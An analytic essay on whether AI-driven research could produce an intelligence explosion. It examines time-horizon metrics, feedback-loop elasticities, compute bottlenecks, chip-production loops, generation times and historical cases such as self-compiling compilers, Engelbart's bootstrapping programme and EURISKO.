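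The horizon is still far from infinite, but it is growing fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. A constant doubling time plots as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If the doubling time shortened, the line would bend upwards, but this would show that ability was accelerating only if each doubling of task length were an equal step in ability.

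The assumption that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount fails for short tasks. Using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, while outside that range each doubling adds a fairly constant amount. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model whose ability improved steadily would appear to leap forward as it passed through the flat range. Today's horizons are well beyond that range, so a logarithmic chart of them is more trustworthy now than it was for earlier models, at least for tasks like those in Fithian's data.

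Choosing an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent makes less difference. METR reports the length of task that models complete at each rate, and according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the two trends are very similar. If the 80 percent horizon is always the same fraction of the 50 percent horizon, both have the same doubling time. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

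The choice of tasks matters more, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it updated them in January. Even the updated set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, which makes long horizons hard to measure precisely. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. This 13-fold range is equivalent to more than a year of progress at the current pace. Errors this large would make a bend in the line difficult to detect on any scale.

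*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that time horizons are probably the wrong measure for detecting an intelligence explosion, because they can go to infinity without other abilities following. That seems right for the final stage. The problem is less serious when the horizon is a rough guide to how much research AI can take over, as Tadepalli uses it, because its scale matters much less when it is only used to estimate another quantity.

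### Why units cancel inside the loop

Cunningham and colleagues' model includes such a step. Higher algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to the research effort, which raises efficiency further. The strength of this part of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch used to compare models before testing them on its own staff's work.

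By one estimate, a one percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's ECI score, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If each point raised research effort by 10 percent, a one percent gain in efficiency would raise research effort by about 0.65 percent.

Suppose Epoch multiplied all its scores by ten. One percent more efficiency would add 0.65 points, ten times as many as before, but each point would be worth only a tenth as much, or about 1 percent more research effort. The result would still be 0.65 percent. The two changes would also cancel if Epoch stretched the scale unevenly, provided that the scale changed smoothly and kept systems in the same order. Where the new scale had twice as many points as the old one, efficiency gains would add twice as many points, and each would be worth half as much.

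Researchers can estimate the strength of the loop without knowing what a point of ECI means. But they must measure both links in the loop on the same scale, and they often take the two measurements from different studies. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their estimate of the extent to which greater capability can substitute for more AI researchers combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

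Cancellation also can't repair a bad ranking. Epoch's tests on its own work suggest that models with equal ECI scores can differ greatly in how well they do research. If so, a single number does not carry all the information from one link to the next. Rescaling would not help, because models with equal scores would still have equal scores afterward.

Units no longer cancel when the claim is that capability itself accelerates. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), the loop runs from ECI to research labour, then to total research effort, and back to ECI. Whether each pass around the loop brings a larger gain than the last depends on how ECI measures capability. Suppose the index stands at 100 and rises by 10 points in the first year, 10.5 in the second and 11 in the third. The yearly gains grow in points, but the growth rate falls from 10 percent to 9.5 percent and then 9.1 percent.

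Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by defining capability as the exponential of ECI, which turns equal differences in points into equal ratios of capability. Capability then accelerates whenever the number of points gained per year rises. This definition is reasonable because ECI has risen by a roughly constant amount each time training computation doubled, over a very wide range. Under this definition, steady percentage growth in efficiency brings steady percentage growth in capability.

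Their model has a separate term for cases where this fails, which they call a superelasticity and which measures how the response of capability to efficiency changes as efficiency rises. The term depends on the units used for capability, and so does the strength of feedback needed for capability to accelerate. For the exponential of ECI they put the term near zero, so capability accelerates under almost the same condition as efficiency. If capability were ECI itself, the term would be about −0.065 at a score of 100, and the loop would have to be stronger by that amount before the growth rate rose. If capability were a success rate close to its ceiling, the loop would have to be at least about twice as strong.

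The same issue affects the most prominent recent estimate of acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate compares points that recent models gained at the top of the index with points that earlier models gained lower down. If the upper points are easier to gain, like the minutes between 2 and 30 on METR's tasks, part of the measured speedup comes from the scale.

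### Chalmers's appeal to intuition

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument for an explosion succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. For example, scores of 100, 110, 121 and so on rise by 10% each generation, but their natural logarithms, 4.61, 4.70, 4.80 and so on, rise by a slightly smaller percentage each time. Strict tracking therefore fails on the logarithmic scale, although the systems are the same and both measures grow without bound. A hundredfold rise takes 49 generations on the original scale and about 4,800 on the logarithmic one.

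Chalmers replies that the only measures of interest are those that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence well enough. The argument is meant to show that there will be AI far more intelligent than people, in the ordinary sense of those words. If superintelligence is defined as 100 times human intelligence, then a system that scores 100 times as high as a human must be one that people would reasonably call superintelligent. Changing the scale alone therefore cannot settle the argument, whether a critic takes logarithms or an advocate chooses a scale on which a slightly better system scores 100 times as much.

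The reply works well for the conclusion, because people can often recognise an enormous difference in ability without a precise scale, as they do between a person and a mouse. It works less well for the proportionality thesis, which is about ratios between systems that may differ only slightly. Whether *G* ever rises a hundredfold can depend on whether its elasticity is 0.95 or 0.99, and probably nobody has intuitions that fine. Our intuitions also come from comparing people and animals, so they may be of little help in comparing two systems far beyond us. Chalmers needs a scale that is intuitive at the end of the process and exact at every step, and he does not provide one.

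A claim about time avoids much of this difficulty. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a case where AI makes progress ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, so each year brings a decade's worth of progress by people alone. That statement is true on every scale that keeps systems in the same order, because it compares how long two processes take to reach the same system. Thorstad divides the singularity hypothesis into three parts. The first specifies a quantity, the second says that its growth will accelerate, and the third predicts a discontinuity in human history. The second part requires units, but a decade of progress every year might well cause the discontinuity even if no growth rate ever rose. However, the claim about time depends on an estimate of how long people would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe directly once AI does much of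 the research.

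## How strong the loop is and how long each turn takes

Measuring algorithmic efficiency on an agreed scale would not show whether it feeds back on itself. A company that halves the computing power needed to run its models can use the spare chips to run twice as many AI researchers or to answer twice as many customer questions. The efficiency gain is the same in both cases, but only the AI researchers directly help find the next one. We therefore also need to know the quantity's return path, meaning the steps by which more of it leads to still more, and how strong each step is and how long it takes.

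### Two routes from efficiency to more efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues draw the return path as a diagram of arrows, each with its own elasticity. In their baseline model, efficiency affects the pace of further improvement by two routes. The direct route exists even if nobody uses AI for research, because the algorithms already found make new ones easier or harder to find. In Jones's law, the strength of this route is the exponent 1 − β. The other route, which they call the core feedback loop, runs through capability. More efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find more improvements.

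The strength of the core loop is again the product of its two elasticities. Adding the direct effect gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

*direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on improvements) > 1*

All the numbers in the table below are invented.

| Invented case | Direct effect | Efficiency on capability | Capability on improvements | Total |
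|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Succeeds | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.09 |

In the failing case, one percent more efficiency makes the systems 0.7 percent more capable, which speeds up improvement by 0.35 percent. The direct effect adds another 0.6 percent. The total of 0.95 percent is less than the one percent gain in efficiency, so the growth rate slowly falls. In the succeeding case, the total is 1.09 percent and the growth rate rises, although no single effect is above 1 percent. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases and the elasticities stay the same, ten doublings take 11.7 years in the failing case and 7.7 years in the succeeding one.

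If one link in the loop is missing, strengthening the others cannot make up for it. For example, if the company didn't use its models for research at all, the total would stay at 0.6 no matter how capable the models became.

To estimate the total from data, Cunningham and colleagues add research effort as a step between capability and improvements. They rewrite the condition as a product of three terms, and this product must exceed 1. The terms are the return to research (the ratio λ/β from Jones's law), how strongly research effort responds to capability, and how strongly capability responds to efficiency.

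The return to research is easier to estimate than λ and β separately. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, growth in research effort must offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1. This method assumes steady growth, so it becomes less reliable when the loop starts to change the growth rate. The researchers have almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, but a rough calculation suggests that each extra ECI point has recently raised research productivity by about 9 percent, below the 15 percent needed for acceleration.

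The elasticities can also change as the technology advances. In Tadepalli's model, progress affects research through two channels, capability and efficiency, and the response of research to further progress converges to that of the slower channel. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the model accelerates, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent.

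### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop needs only the capabilities that help improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow". They call the capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy "broad". Broad capabilities also rise with efficiency, but in this version of the model they don't feed back into efficiency, so they may not accelerate when it does.

In the succeeding case, the total was 1.09. If the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities weakens by 0.2 percent for every one percent gain in efficiency, the total for broad capabilities is 1.09 − 0.2 = 0.89, which is below 1. After efficiency has doubled ten times, it is growing almost twice as fast as at the start, while broad capabilities are growing less than half as fast.

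Cunningham and colleagues think something like this could happen if larger training runs are enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms but not in areas where good training data is scarce. They think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, and expect it to be concentrated in software, games, mathematics and other work that is easy to check. Good's intelligence explosion covered every intellectual activity, so narrow acceleration alone would not amount to one.

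They admit that the line between the two kinds is much less clear in practice. A system that optimizes only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help almost everywhere.

### Why a spurt can stall

AI may also help with only some parts of making a model. Suppose that training requires two processes, each taking 50 hours of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If the computing costs add up, the overall efficiency *A* depends on the efficiencies of the two parts, *A₁* and *A₂*, as follows:

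*1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂*

The table shows what happens as AI improves *A₂* and *A₁* stays the same. Efficiencies are relative to their starting levels.

| Efficiency of the improved part | Total computation | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from 1% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 1 | 0.50% |
| 2 | 75 hours | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 55 hours | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 50.5 hours | 1.98 | 0.01% |
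| Unlimited | 50 hours | 2 | None |

If a computation has two equal parts, unlimited progress on one of them only doubles overall efficiency. This is Amdahl's law. Making a part one percent more efficient raises overall efficiency by about one percent times that part's share of the remaining computation, and this share shrinks towards zero as the part improves. A feedback loop that depends on improving this part can therefore accelerate at first and then stall, which is how Cunningham and colleagues explain one kind of growth spurt.

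The size of the spurt depends on how much of the work AI can't improve. If that part took only one of the 100 hours, overall efficiency could rise a hundredfold before the stall, and many people would probably call that an explosion. A laboratory could also move its human researchers to that part, though progress there would be at a human pace.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, for example in making models run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. Knowing which algorithms AI is improving would therefore help show whether an acceleration is likely to last.

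### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Testing a new idea in AI research usually takes computing power, so beyond some point, adding more AI researchers may not speed up progress unless they also get more chips for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

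How serious the objection is depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily research can replace one input with another. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out what it implies when the supply of chips is fixed:

- Above 1, extra thinking can make up for the lack of extra experiments, and the loop accelerates if λ is greater than β, as before.
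- At exactly 1, extra thinking still helps, but λ counts only in proportion to labour's weight in research. If λ is 0.8, β is 0.5 and labour's weight is one half, λ counts as 0.4 and the loop no longer accelerates.
- Below 1, research effort has a ceiling, no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would require the direct effect alone to exceed 1, in which case human researchers could set one off without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

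One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computation comes from 27 yearly observations of the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is above 1 if laboratories use more than one percent more computation per employee when wages rise by one percent relative to the price of computation. The estimate was 2.58, so thinking and computation seem to replace each other easily.

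Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of computation, assuming that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and got an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. The results differ so much because computation became far cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that experiments at their scale became more expensive relative to wages.

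I would not put much weight on either number. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-scale experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile. When they calculated the price of computation differently, it dropped from above 1 to 0.89, though that is still within the margin of error of 1. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments need more computation as the largest models grow.

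More efficient algorithms don't automatically remove the bottleneck. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also improve the frontier model that the experiments are meant to inform, so a laboratory can run only as many frontier-scale experiments as before. Better researchers might overcome this by learning more from small experiments. If they can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand with the compute they would have used for one. A fixed improvement in extrapolation wouldn't change the condition for an explosion, but AI systems that kept getting better at it could.

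*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, contains some evidence that thinking longer helps. One version of an AI researcher, running on Anthropic's Opus 5.0, had to keep working until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the results that would make it abandon an experiment early. Across four settings, the more tokens Opus 5.0 generated, the more it got out of its experimental computation. But generating those tokens also requires chips, and the result doesn't show how far the gains would continue.

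### Loops through chips

AI could also help supply more computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a software loop and two whose turns take longer. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build the factories and produce the chips.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Room for growth |
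|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The room for growth is measured in effective compute. Forethought describes all these numbers as very rough. The percentages assume that AI has taken over the relevant work and that nothing like regulation or war interferes.

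The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. In the past, each doubling of hardware research produced roughly five doublings in the computation a dollar buys, compared with perhaps one or slightly more for software. The chip production loop looks stronger still, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design makes output grow faster than the number of robots. Scarce raw materials could reduce that growth.

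A weak software loop does not rule out an explosion, because the three loops can run together. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for software and chip technology combined and at 90 percent for all three. If acceleration requires all three loops, the explosion starts slowly, because each round requires building new factories, but it could later become extremely fast.

Cunningham and colleagues add a financial loop that needs no robots. More capable systems earn more revenue, which pays for chips and data that make the next systems more capable. In principle, this could sustain an acceleration without better algorithms. Investors currently provide much of the money, so the loop also depends on their expectations.

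These longer loops also change which inputs the definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds fixed. The definition fixes outside inputs, and chips are an outside input to the software loop but an output of the chip-production loop. Two people could disagree about whether the same acceleration sustains itself because only one of them counts chip factories as part of the system.

### Generation time

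Each turn of the loop takes time because developers have to build an improvement into a system, test it and put the system to work before it can speed up research. An elasticity doesn't measure this delay, and the equation *Ȧ = kAʳ* omits it by treating feedback as continuous, with each improvement speeding up research immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one turn the "generation time", by analogy with populations and nuclear chain reactions.

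Suppose a system's ability starts at 2, each turn of the loop takes a year, and each turn adds the square of the current ability.

| Year | Ability | Average doubling time over the past year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | |
| 1 | 6 | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 42 | 4.3 months |
| 3 | 1,806 | 2.2 months |
| 4 | 3,263,442 | 1.1 months |

The continuous version of this rule, *Ȧ = A²*, reaches infinity after six months, before the yearly loop has completed its first turn. The yearly loop outgrows every exponential, and its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but it never reaches infinity, because by any given date it has completed a finite number of turns and each has added a finite amount.

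For a singularity, the turns themselves must get shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves exactly what this takes. If *Tₙ* is the length of the *n*th turn and *Aₙ* is the ability after it, the theorem states that *A* has a finite-time singularity if and only if

1. the turn times *T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …* add up to a finite total, and
2. the gains add up without limit, so that *Aₙ* eventually passes every level for good.

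Both conditions are necessary. If the turn times have no finite total, the loop completes only finitely many turns by any date, so *A* is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, *A* never passes a certain level, however many turns there are. The two conditions together are also sufficient. When both hold, *A* passes any given level after finitely many turns, because the gains have no finite total. Those turns end before the total time is up, because the later turns also take time. *A* therefore passes every level before then.

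Turn times of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on satisfy the first condition because they add up to a finite total of 4 years. A loop that keeps doubling its researchers' speed can therefore reach a singularity. Turn times of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on also shrink towards zero, but they don't satisfy the condition because their total grows without limit.

A loop that easily meets one condition still has no singularity if it fails the other. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows this by comparing two loops. In the first, the *n*th turn takes 1/*n* years and multiplies ability by 2 raised to the power of the ability itself. Ability grows faster than any ordinary exponential, but the loop has no singularity. In the second, the *n*th turn takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to ability, yet the loop reaches a singularity after about 100 years.

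Generation times probably cannot approach zero in practice. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and developing a better way to train models takes months. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. This fast loop would probably run out of improvements soon unless the model changed too.

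Suppose the first turn takes 26 weeks, each later turn takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and every turn raises ability by 10 percent. With no minimum length for a turn, infinitely many turns would fit into 260 weeks. If no turn can take less than a week, the loop reaches that minimum after 31 turns and 250 weeks, with ability about 19 times its starting level. Growth is only exponential from then on, but ability still rises about 140-fold in the following year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this general pattern as quite plausible. A slow exponential driven by people would speed up into a much faster one driven by machines, which would later level off as the room for improvement ran out.

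Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result with continuous growth. They add a fixed delay before an improvement in AI starts to help with research, and find that any such delay, however short, prevents a singularity. Growth can still be fast if the delay is short. If λ/β is above 1, the number of doublings so far is eventually multiplied by λ/β during each delay. With their illustrative ratio of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the number of doublings would eventually grow by 39 percent every three months.

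### What measurements can show

Both conditions in the theorem are about an endless series of turns, so no finite number of observations can establish that they hold. In the two loops with turn times of 1/*n* and 1/*n*^1.01 years, the first million turns take 14.4 and 13.5 years, but only the second loop would finish endlessly many turns in a finite time. A falling generation time, like an elasticity above 1, is therefore only limited evidence that a singularity lies ahead.

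Even showing that progress is accelerating now takes a fair amount of data. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement and has to tell whether the rate of improvements is constant or rising. The observer already knows the starting rate and how much each improvement would raise it if it were rising. If each improvement raises *A* by 10 percent, and the rate rises as it would with *r* = 1.39, then by their formula the observer needs roughly 30 improvements to reach a 5 percent risk of error, by which time *A* has risen more than 15-fold. With improvements of 1 percent, the observer needs roughly 130, and *A* has risen less than fourfold. Real observers would presumably need longer, because they see papers and product releases rather than individual improvements and don't know in advance what the starting rate is or how much it would rise.

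*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and later reinforcement learning. These figures would show how close the loop is to its shortest practical generation time, though they could not prove that a singularity was coming. Chan and colleagues note that there is still no direct evidence on how much slow processes could hold back AI research.

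### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines the strength of the loop with its delay, using a number like the one that shows whether an epidemic will spread:

*R = χa / σ*

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Only a fraction of this, *χ* (chi), remains after testing, training and deployment. The term *σ* (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if *R* is above 1, and to a smaller one if *R* is below 1.

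This is nearly the same test as the one for the core feedback loop. Burtsev measures research ability on a logarithmic scale, so *χa* corresponds to the strength of the core loop and *σ* to 1 minus the direct effect. In the invented cases above, *R* would be 0.35/0.4, or about 0.88, where the loop failed and 0.49/0.4, or about 1.23, where it succeeded. Burtsev acknowledges that the two conditions are closely related. The formula adds the fraction *χ*, which does not depend on how autonomous the AI is. *χ* can be high in a laboratory where people quickly check and adopt AI's ideas, and is low in a fully automatic laboratory whose results keep failing their tests.

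Fast progress does not by itself show that *R* is above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, more researchers or more money speed up progress but leave *R* unchanged, because the difficulty also rises faster. A loop with *R* above 1 can also start so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress.

However much research a laboratory does, the delay limits how fast a small lead over its expected path can grow. The lead's growth rate cannot exceed the natural logarithm of *R* divided by the delay. If *R* is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the lead takes at least ten months to double. Cutting the delay to three months would halve that minimum, but hiring more researchers would not lower it.

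*R* can also fall back below 1 as research gets harder, but the progress made in the meantime remains. Burtsev simulates this with invented parameters and two milestones, at 50 and 80 percent of the way to the limit of the current research approach. Without any feedback from AI, the simulation reaches them after 24 and 96 years. With feedback too weak to ever bring *R* up to 1, it takes about 21 and 74 years. With the strongest feedback, it reaches the first milestone after 4.5 years and the second less than six months later. These times are not forecasts, but the weak case shows that feedback can bring the second milestone forward by about 22 years even if *R* never reaches 1.

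The loop may also extend beyond a single company. Suppose that two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own work, and that each gains another 0.5 from the other's published results, shared tools and former employees. Leaving delays aside, neither could sustain the amplification alone, but their combined *R* is 1.2. A measurement at either laboratory that left out what it learns from the other would find only 0.7.

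## Whether tools that make better tools count

If a feedback loop can include two laboratories, it can also include a factory. Toolmakers used tools to make better tools for centuries before anyone built a computer. If that was recursive self-improvement, it has rarely led to anything like an explosion.

### Lathes, compilers and chips

A screw-cutting lathe has a long threaded rod, the lead screw, which turns to move the cutting tool along the workpiece. The lathe can cut lead screws for other lathes, and precision increases from one generation to the next. But a lathe tends to pass on its own errors to whatever it cuts, so much of the gain must come from the people using it. For example, machinists can make a flat surface without copying one by scraping three metal plates until each fits the other two. Two plates can fit together if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can all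 fit one another only if they are flat. A more precise lathe lets engineers build things they couldn't build before, but it doesn't make them better at thinking of designs.

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run, and an optimizing compiler also makes the program faster. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can compile itself. Yudkowsky discusses this case in a 2008 blog post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Because an optimizing compiler must not change what a program does, one that has compiled itself runs faster but produces the same output as before, so compiling itself a second time gains nothing.

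Yudkowsky allows one exception, a compiler that runs out of time before it has tried every optimization. Suppose it makes itself 20 percent faster. The new version gets through 20 percent more work in the same time, so if the gains are proportional to the work, it finds a total speed-up of 24 percent. The next version finds 24.8 percent, and the total never passes 25. Speed feeds back on itself here, but each round adds only a fifth as much as the one before, and programmers still have to invent any new kinds of optimization.

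The case for calling chip-design software recursive is stronger. Engineers decide what a chip should do and how its main parts fit together. Software then helps them place billions of transistors, route the wires between them and check for errors, which no team could do by hand. The new chips provide more computing power, which engineers can use to try more layouts and run more checks on the next chip. The new chips therefore improve the ability to design, at least for the parts of the work that software handles.

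### Counting every tool

On the inclusive view, all three cases count. In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Tools can aid each other in a cycle, where A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. They improve together especially quickly when the cycles are short and the aid is strong, which roughly corresponds to a short generation time and a strong loop.

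Hanson thinks such bursts usually run out quickly. He counts at most three in human history that have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He says growth rates rose about a hundredfold around the time farming began.

If tools that help make better tools count, then almost all technology counts, as Cunningham and colleagues noted. A plough, for example, helps to feed the smith who makes the next plough. Knowing that a technology counts therefore helps us very little in predicting how fast it will improve.

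But the inclusive view is also awkward for anyone who expects AI to be different. Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools that aid one another and plans to keep improving them in secret until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Investors would presumably want strong evidence before believing this plan. Hanson asks why anyone should find it more plausible that a small team of AI minds could do the same.

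### Engelbart's bootstrapping programme

Hanson's closest real example of UberTool is the work of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed a research programme on computer systems that would help people solve complex problems. He wanted programmers to be the first users, partly because the research required a lot of programming. A group of four to six people would build tools for their own work and then use those tools to build better ones.

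Engelbart called this positive feedback "regenerative". His test was whether the group became quicker at writing a working program or at finding the flaws in an existing one. This suits a feedback loop because it measures the group's ability to make further tools, not the quality of the tools. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, he planned for the group to adopt more careful scientific methods. In a second phase, one group would keep improving the researchers' own tools while another turned the results into systems for the outside world.

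Engelbart's team built a surprising amount of this. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concludes that the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. He doubts that a few more big ideas would have helped much, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

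Yudkowsky replied in the post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", which gives two reasons why the loop was weak. One is that computers helped with only a small part of the thinking. A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but the writer still has to come up with the argument. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the intellectual work of writing went into dealing with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 percent would be only 2 percent.

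The other reason is that most of the progress the team relied on happened elsewhere. Engelbart had to buy his chips and electricity from other companies, and his tools didn't improve those. If a team produces only 1 percent of the progress it uses, making its own work 50 percent more productive adds only 0.5 percent to the total. The two reductions multiply, so an expected gain of 20 percent shrinks to 2 percent because of the hidden thinking, and then to 0.02 percent because the team produces only 1 percent of the progress it uses.

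These numbers are only illustrations, and Hanson doubted a similar one, Yudkowsky's suggestion that a computer might give people a 10 percent advantage. Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10 percent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is improvement that people can reinvest in still better tools, and that most office work doesn't qualify. He also doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

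Neither of them had measured the effect on toolmaking, and Engelbart's project can't settle the question, because a team can lose its funding for reasons other than a weak loop. The project does show that the apparent strength of a loop depends on where one draws its boundary. The mouse spread around the world, and any help it gave to later toolmakers went to the whole industry, so a loop too weak to notice inside one team could have been much stronger across all of computing.

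### Whether the designing mind has to change

The restrictive answer excludes lathes, compilers and chip-design software because the mind that does the designing stays the same. *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Muehlhauser and Salamon on this point, who write that when a machine intelligence improves itself, "it improves the intelligence that does the improving".

Yudkowsky supports this answer with an ordered list of five levels: evolution, which produced the brain; the brain's own algorithms; methods of thinking such as science; ordinary knowledge; and particular problems such as building a bridge. A change at one level affects every level after it, so changes to the brain's algorithms should matter far more than changes to the tools for a particular job. Yudkowsky writes that the outcome might have been different if every click of Engelbart's mouse had raised his IQ by a point.

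Hanson replied that many important innovations gave people new things they could deliberately improve, and that each made it easier to improve everything else. He asked why only changes to our mental architecture should be called recursive.

One of Yudkowsky's own examples supports Hanson here, because it shows that a program can rewrite the rules it designs with and still stop improving. In the 1980s the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to design things such as circuits and the fleets for a space war game. It became champion of the game without having played a human before. EURISKO also had heuristics for suggesting new heuristics, and it could apply these to themselves. Yudkowsky considers it more recursive in an important sense than humans or natural selection, yet it ran out of useful improvements even with Lenat's help.

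Yudkowsky attributes EURISKO's failure to a lack of insight, by which he means abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier. That seems plausible. If so, changing the designer is not enough, because the changes must also make it sufficiently better at finding more changes. We would have to ask whether a tool also makes its designer sufficiently better at this.

The boundary between the designer and the tools is also unclear. Engelbart treated people and their tools as a single system. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he called it H-LAM/T, short for humans with the language, artifacts and methodology they have trained in. On this view, people are already augmented, and the task is to augment them further.

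Chalmers takes a similar view when he discusses the "extended mind", an idea he developed with the philosopher Andy Clark in 1998. People might become more intelligent through drugs, surgery or brain implants, or by surrounding the brain with increasingly sophisticated technology. Chalmers stipulates that technologically extended minds count as artificial systems, so a sufficiently intelligent one would be an AI+.

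If we draw the boundary this way, the designer of a chip consists of an engineer, the design software and the computers that run it. Each generation of chips then changes the designer, so the restrictive answer no longer excludes chip design. It would still exclude the lathe if better lathes didn't improve anyone's thinking.

Chalmers thinks enhanced people could find further enhancements that we could not, and this could start an intelligence explosion. But he expects the brain at the centre of the system to limit its speed, and perhaps what it can think about. He suspects that such enhancement is at best the first stage of an explosion, after which wholly artificial systems would take over. So even someone who treats a person with tools as one improving system can expect the unimproved brain to limit that system.

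### Chollet's argument from civilization

François Chollet also treats people and their tools as one system, but he does so to argue that an intelligence explosion is impossible. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the summary of his 2017 essay on the subject. He writes that human intelligence is mostly outside our brains, in our civilization, and that "we are our tools". He argues that our environment, not our brains, currently limits our intelligence, and that the larger system of people and tools has long been improving itself without exploding.

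Chollet concludes that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions prevent recursively self-improving systems from achieving exponential progress in practice, so they tend to improve linearly or along an S-shaped curve. In an interview clip, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he says that scientific progress is not exploding and that the number of published papers really indicates how many resources science consumes.

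Chollet is right that counting papers confuses effort with results. But whether results have grown linearly depends on how one scores discoveries, and there is no agreed scale. The claim that exponential progress cannot happen also seems too strong, since the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades and chips improved exponentially for more than forty years. Chollet could fairly reply that both needed ever more people and money, but the claim would then be only that exponential progress does not sustain itself.

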